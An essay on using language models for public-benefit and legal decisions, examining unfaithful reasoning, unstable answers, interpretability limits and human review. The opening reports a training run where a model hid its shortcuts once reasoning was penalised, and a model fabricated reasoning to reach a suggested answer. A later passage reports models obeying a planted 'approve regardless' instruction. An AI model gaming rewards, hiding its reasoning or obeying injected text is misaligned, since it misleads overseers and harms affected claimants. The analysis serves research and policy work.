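A developer might try to train a model not to rely on improper factors by penalizing reasoning that mentions them. Google has published evidence that this can make the reasoning less informative. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn high marks without doing the task properly. Google's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes that passage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents Google's safety work on the model.

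Over that run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it did not mention about quadrupled.

In a comparable run without this penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had stopped it from mentioning them. Google did not use the run for any product, and the exact figures may not hold for other tasks. But an agency that buys a model should ask whether the developer trained it to make its reasoning look acceptable. If so, reasoning that doesn't mention nationality would be weak evidence that nationality played no part.

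### Asking the same question again

An office can test a model without deciding whether its reasoning is faithful. If the facts and the law in Ana's file produced the decision, the model should reach the same decision when the office runs the file again or when Ana words her letter differently.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They put each case to three models 20 times, with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 did not give the same answer every time on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The analyses differed only in the weight given to each argument. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to the Virginia judge's coin toss,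 though unlike the judge, who gave no legal analysis, the models produced a competent one for whichever side they picked.

Those models are now old, and the cases were difficult enough to divide judges. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used more ordinary complaints about financial companies from the CFPB's public database. Language models were instructed to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older or less educated writer, while keeping every fact. On 1,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time.

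These rates look low partly because the models seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini did so for 8.6% of versions. In half of the 3.8% of pairs that differ, the first version is the one that won, so the chance that a winning complaint would have lost in another style is about

0.019 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 22%.

The same calculation gives about 28% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the rewrites may have accidentally changed a fact. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites given to GPT-4o-mini for changes that could affect the outcome. One flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%. The instability was nearly the same when Priest excluded the flagged rewrites.

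The models favored writers who sounded older, better educated or better off, but by no more than half a percentage point in each case. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style removed most of GPT-4o-mini's preference for educated and well-off writers. The rewriting did not make individual decisions more stable, perhaps because the standard version is just another wording.

The model's answer also depends on how the office words its question. Some American judges have asked chatbots how ordinary people would understand a phrase in a legal text. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, wording each question in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.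 Most of these models were small or old, and some of the wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people as well. Even so, GPT-4 gave the same judgment on at least eight of the nine wordings in only 68 of the 138 disputes. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. An official who wanted to refuse Ana could do this and put only the last reply in her file.

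Models do much better when a clear rule settles the case. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models cases such as a mortgage applicant whose credit score is 672 when the minimum is 680. Adding a moving story of hardship made almost no difference to the decisions, and shifted them by only 0.8 points in a further set of immigration cases. But seven of the eight models reversed their decisions when the researchers added a plain instruction to approve the case regardless. An office using such models would therefore have to stop claimants from slipping instructions like this into their letters.

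In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran had GPT-5 decide which of two states' laws governed the damages for a car accident. They used eight versions of the case that Klerman and Spamann had written for an earlier experiment, varying the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy. They ran each version 25 times, and GPT-5 gave the answer they treated as legally correct all 200 times. Half of the versions required applying a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, although Klerman and Spamann had designed the case so that the standard also pointed to one answer. *Judge AI* (2026), a companion study about a war crimes case, found that the effect of sympathy varied between models.

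The models in these experiments differ in age and faced different questions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the contrast. But a model may plausibly be most consistent where the law gives one answer, and least consistent where the model could write a good opinion for either side.

An office could try to make its model more consistent by showing it similar past decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on a request that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in 3 of 6 tries without past cases. The model approved the request in none of 6 tries when shown three past cases marked as denied, and in all 6 when the same cases were marked as approved. Its answers became consistent, but they followed the recorded outcomes. If clerks had wrongly refused three people with back wages, the model might refuse Ana only because a search had retrieved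 those three files.

### Looking inside the model

Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while writing. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) contains an example in which this exposed a false piece of reasoning:

1. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down. They added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4.
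2. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that five times 0.8 is 4, and that the answer was therefore 4.
3. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute that splits its internal activity into "features". A feature is a pattern that tends to occur with something a person can name, such as a number or a place.
4. They traced which features had led the model to write 0.8. These included features for the 4 in the question and for the coming multiplication by five.
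5. They concluded that the model had worked backwards. It had not calculated the cosine, but had picked the value that would lead to the suggested answer.

The cosine is really about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Researchers can check this kind of tracing by altering the features and seeing whether the output changes. In another example from the same work, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

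For one short question, researchers could show that a step in the written reasoning did not come from where it appeared to. A court would want to know whether the same is true of the reasons in Ana's letter, but the method is far from being able to show that. The substitute only approximates the real model, and the researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, while Ana's file and the reasoning about it might run to thousands of words. An expert would also need access to the model's weights, which a vendor may refuse.

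Even with that access, the expert would have to interpret the results. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* observes that a model's internal activity contains no "sentence-shaped reason" to copy out. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model's stated reasons with what researchers can read from its internal activity using linear probes, simple models trained to detect a particular piece of information. But a probe that detected Ana's nationality would show only that the model had registered it, as expected if the file mentions it. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* reported that interpretability tools had not improved explanations of how Qwen3-8B, a small model, behaves.

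US federal courts admit expert testimony only if it rests on reliable methods, and judges often ask how frequently a method is wrong. None of this research gives an error rate for a claim such as "the model stopped Ana's benefit because of her nationality".

A simpler experiment could provide better evidence today. An auditor could change the nationality in Ana's file and run both versions 100 times. If the model stopped her benefit in 80 runs with her real nationality and in 50 with another, the difference would be far too large to put down to chance, and the evidence would concern her own case. As with feature attribution, the result depends on what the auditor substitutes, so trying several nationalities would be sensible. *Thought Branches* (2025) repeats runs in more detail, restarting the reasoning from different sentences to find where a hint begins to shift the answer. Both tests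 require the office to have kept the exact model, prompt and settings it used.

### Whether the real reason matters

The office might reply that none of this matters as long as its letter gives Ana a good reason. Courts often do not consider what a decision-maker was actually thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that courts should not probe the mental processes of an official who had decided a case. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), it held that police may stop a driver who has broken a traffic rule even if their real aim is to look for drugs. An appeals court will also uphold a trial judge's correct decision when the judge gave a wrong reason for it.

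The rule against contrived reasons, which the government broke in the census case, counts against accepting reasons written by a model. Salem, in The Regulatory Review, accepts that human officials can hide their reasons too. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, might quietly consider costs when it sets air quality standards, although the statute forbids this. Courts respond by policing the agency's procedures. Salem doubts that courts should extend this compromise to AI. They accept it for people only out of necessity, and no agency has to use a model. Officials also take an oath, and laws protect them if they report wrongdoing.

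Hidden reasons may be easier to find in a language model than in an official, even without a whistleblower, if the agency preserves the model and lets outsiders test it. Testers can have the model decide the same case 100 times with a different nationality in the file, which nobody can make an official do.

*Chenery* suggests that the real reason for a decision matters more when the law leaves the decision-maker more choice. The Court explained there that it could correct a trial judge's legal reasoning because sending a case back would waste time when the law allows only one result. It could not do the same with the commission's reasoning, because no court can make a choice that Congress has left to an agency.

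If benefits law counted wages in the month they arrive, and the payroll record showed €3,900 for March, every competent decision-maker would have to stop Ana's payments. A letter stating the rule and the figure would justify the decision whatever had happened inside the model, and she could check both. In cases like this, where models also seem most consistent, a reason that justifies the decision is enough, but it has to be correct. If the law counts wages in the month the person earned them, the model's letter is inadequate even if it accurately describes how the model decided, because the office could have looked up in the payroll record when Ana earned the wages.

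When an official must judge whether a project deserves a grant or whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth, there are usually respectable reasons on both sides. A language model can write either set, so a respectable reason in the decision letter proves very little about why an applicant was refused. She may have lost on the merits or because of how she worded a sentence. For these decisions, the stated reason should be the one that determined the outcome, and at present an agency that lets a language model decide cannot promise that it is.

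When the law forbids using a factor, the actual cause of a decision matters even if the decision-maker has little or no discretion. A high ratio of debt to income may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but the lender has still discriminated if it would have approved the same applicant with a different religion. An office also discriminates if it stops benefits only for people who are over the limit but uses nationality to choose whom to check.

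An agency could still use a language model for discretionary decisions if it had the model draft the best case for each side and left the choice to an official. The reasons in the decision letter would then have to be the official's own, so she would need to read the file and weigh the arguments herself.

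## Human reviewers, and the comparison with human decisions

Courts and legislators often rely on a human to make automated decisions acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they had other reasons for the sentence. But a person can sign a decision without making it. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities, for instance, let DOGE send out termination letters over his name. If an official at Ana's benefits office confirms 400 scores in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. The official has not looked into Ana's wages, so her only reason for stopping the benefit is the score, and the decision is as arbitrary as it would be without her review.

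### When the score is already the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

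On SCHUFA's argument, nobody had to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA would then need to qualify for one of the article's exceptions, and people could ask it about the logic involved.

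The ruling depends on what lenders do in practice. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court of Justice relied on this description, and that it was not obvious that a score could count as a decision. If lenders often departed from the scores, another court could reach a different result.

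The case involved two organizations, so it does not settle when an official relies too heavily on a score from her own office's model. The same reasoning could still apply. If officials stop benefits in nearly every case scored 0.60 or higher, the score determines the outcome even though an official signs the letter.

Ana's office could test for this. Suppose the claims above its cut-off have an average score of 0.75 and the model is well calibrated. Then about 25 of every 100 such claims involve no overpayment, and an official who establishes the facts should let those claimants keep their benefits. An official who stops 99 benefits out of 100 is almost certainly following the score.

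### What a reviewer needs

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But warning an official about this bias does not give her the means to disagree with the system's score.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions for useful oversight. Reviewers must know they may override the system, and doing so must not harm their careers when managers reward speed. Their training should include cases the system is known to have got wrong. When they make a decision, they also need information about the system's confidence and limits.

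Besides information about the model, Ana's reviewer needs the payroll record or the employer's letter, enough time to read it, and the power to continue the benefit while waiting for a reply. The office should record each departure from the score, the reason for it, and whether the departure later proved right.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight also depends on which outputs reach the reviewer. If Ana's office sent only scores between 0.60 and 0.65 to an official, a claimant whom the model wrongly scored at 0.90 would get no review. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that public bodies record who can scrutinize a system and what triggers action.

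### Two scores for one applicant

Of the 100 equally accurate models in Ana's case, 60 would stop her benefit and 40 would not. Even a conscientious official might decide differently depending on which model's score the official sees. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions round.

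They trained two models on the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant. The models used the same method and the same kinds of facts. Model 1 learned from applicants in 2020–21, while Model 2 also learned from those in 2019–20. In tests on other applicants, the models were about equally accurate.

Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. For each of the 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, without telling them which model it was. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone.

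The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. If the officers were swayed by the score they happened to see, they should have admitted more of these applicants when they saw the higher one:

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
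| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

The overall effect of 0.42 points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily as the models disagreed more. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 3.7 percentage points when Model 2's score was four points higher than Model 1's, but lowered it by 4.7 points when Model 2's score was five points higher.

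Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, so the higher score might still have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter in relative terms.

The experiment also cannot show why the scores made so little difference. Lee and colleagues note that officers may have given them little weight, or may have relied on them but ignored modest differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models predicted the university's own choices. Since both models learned from the same university's past decisions, a bias they shared could have influenced the officers without showing up in the comparison.

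The university presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. In that setting, experienced officers who read the whole file seem to have kept most of the arbitrary difference between the models from affecting their decisions. Ana's office treats a score of 0.60 as a reason to stop a benefit, so the scores might well influence its officials more.

### Following, correcting and overriding

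A reviewer who often agrees with a system might have reached the same decisions without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that predicts whether arrested people will miss court or commit new crimes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases. Decisions about cash bail matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and it did not significantly improve the decisions.

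Explicit advice can have a larger effect. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. An office that wants independent review might therefore show its officials the evidence without telling them what the system would do.

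Reviewers can also disagree with a system often without correcting its faults. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever system it came from, so their disagreement did not filter out the discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. An agency therefore has to remove discrimination from the system itself rather than rely on reviewers to correct it.

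Lee and colleagues also describe earlier field studies in which reviewers did better. In one, workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for further investigation in Allegheny County, and workers reduced that gap to 9%. By contrast, judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black.

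The most detailed evidence on whether overriding a risk tool helps comes from a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases, which the court had assigned to judges more or less at random. The judges overrode the tool in 18% of them. The study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

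Researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, meaning that more of the people they released missed court or were arrested again, while the other 10% did better. For nearly 70% of the judges, overrides of the tool were no better than random.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, so an office cannot identify its better reviewers by counting overrides. The judges differed in how they used facts the tool did not consider. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

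In Dane County, however, the tool alone did worse than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its advice, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it about 25% of the time. Many of the tool's mistakes were recommendations of cash bail for people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted this strictness against the tool, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. The results may therefore differ because the studies used different measures, as well as because they examined different tools and judges.

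Most tools in these court studies are also simple. In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use for risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A judge can notice that a list of points omits something. Someone reviewing an opaque score has less information, so these studies may overestimate how well reviewers of opaque systems would do.

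### How much human deciders differ

People also decide inconsistently without any software. At the San Francisco Immigration Court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions. In New York, the rates ranged from 92.4% to 2.6%. If the two San Francisco judges had heard the same cases and kept those rates, they would have disagreed about at least

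97.1% − 4.8% = 92.3%

of them. Pairs of the Catalan prison models disagreed about only 9% of people on average, though they had a different task.

Some of the spread arises because judges hear different kinds of cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) explains that a judge's rate also depends on the applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers and whether they are in detention.

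The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to control for such differences in *Asylum* (2016). Using cases from May 2007 to the end of fiscal 2014, it estimated how much the chance of being granted asylum would vary between judges for an applicant with average characteristics. This chance varied by 47 percentage points for people who had applied on their own initiative, and by 57 points for those who first applied in immigration court. The GAO could not control for the merits of each claim because its data did not record them. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that other studies found extreme variation even where courts assigned asylum and immigration cases at random, so differences in the strength of claims are unlikely to explain all of it.

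The same judge may also decide differently in different years. TRAC studied 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied asylum in a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. By June 2026, judges across the country were granting asylum in 5.5% of cases. When judges deny nearly every case, they can differ less from one another, but this does not show that they are deciding better.

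Judges, like language models, can write respectable explanations that leave out what mattered to the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases, in which courts say they weigh as many as thirteen factors but appear to use only two. In an older study, bail judges claimed to consider factors such as employment and local ties, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

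### Whether machines face a double standard

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. An official only has to give the kind of reasons that people normally use to justify what they do, without describing what happened in his brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the same should be enough for software.

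This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a model's calculations. It does not help Ana's office much, because a score alone would not meet the standard for human decisions either. A court would not accept a clerk's decision to stop her benefit if his only explanation was that he was 62% sure.

Critics can also reply that people, unlike models, can answer questions. The trademark and bail studies weaken this reply, since a judge may sincerely name factors that had no effect on the decision. But questions can still produce useful information, as they did when the less accurate bail judges said how much weight they gave to race. They can also change the decision. If Ana tells an auditor about her back wages, he has to accept the explanation or say why he doesn't, and she can check his answer against the payroll record. A language model could also respond to her letter,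 but unlike an official, it can't testify under oath or lose its job for lying, so the office would still need someone to take responsibility for what the model wrote.

Another reply is that different officials make different mistakes, while a model repeats the same one. Suppose 100 claimants a year receive several months' back wages at once, and three of the office's ten clerks wrongly stop benefits in such cases. If the clerks share the work equally, 30 people wrongly lose their benefits, but the inconsistency with the other 70 decisions may alert the office. A model that misclassifies back wages might stop all 100 benefits, and there would be no inconsistency to alert the office.

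But when clerks vary, a claimant's benefit depends on who gets her file, which is the same complaint made about asylum judges. Different clerks or judges can also make the same mistake. Research covered by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that bail judges tended to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk when the current charge was serious. Once the office discovers that its model misreads back wages, it can search for every affected claim and correct all 100. The risk of repeated mistakes is therefore a good reason to audit a model continually, but not to assume that clerks are better.

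Critics also point out that appeal bodies are designed to review people. An appeal is most useful if the second decision-maker does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a clerk and an appeal officer each reject 20% of valid claims, and their mistakes are independent. If everyone who is wrongly rejected appeals,

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

of valid claims fail both times. If the appeal officer merely reruns the same model, the figure stays at 20%. Two people who share some assumptions would fall somewhere in between.

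An agency can design an appeal process that works for a model's decisions. It can keep the version of the model that made the decision, give the appeal officer other evidence and let her disregard the score. The lack of a suitable appeal is therefore a reason not to use a system until the agency provides one.

### When the machine is more accurate

None of these replies shows that people make fewer mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions made by an algorithm. The algorithm could have reduced crime, which they measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Even a model that only predicted what the judges would do did better than the judges, perhaps because it copied their usual practice without their inconsistencies.

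These are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who had been randomly assigned similar cases. Other comparisons, such as the one in Dane County, are less favorable to the software, so an agency would need evidence about its own system and staff.

If that evidence shows the system is better, a right to a human decision would make many decisions worse. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. It would be hard to justify that to the victims of the additional crimes by saying that a judge, unlike the tool, can be questioned. The double-standard objection succeeds here, so an agency should not have to let officials override an accurate system whenever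 they like, or make the system explain more than an official could.

The claimant still has a right to add facts, because even a very accurate model has no information about Ana's back wages. The office could let the model make the initial choice and allow an official to depart from it only because of a specific fact the model lacked. The less accurate bail judges also relied on such facts and misjudged them, so the office would have to check whether each official's departures turned out to be right. It can do this with payroll records.

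The need for someone to take responsibility also remains, though that person doesn't have to decide every case. A senior official could answer for choosing the model, setting the cut-off and correcting mistakes. The office must also name someone who can restore a benefit when a claimant disproves the reason for stopping it.

For asylum claims, it is often unclear what greater accuracy would mean, because no later record shows whether most of the people granted asylum would have been persecuted at home. If developers trained a model on past decisions, an applicant's outcome would no longer depend on which judge she got. But the model would have learned from judges who granted nearly every claim and judges who granted almost none, and its answers would depend on which years of decisions the developers chose. The government would still owe a refused applicant a reason for rejecting her own account,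 which an average of past judges' decisions does not provide.
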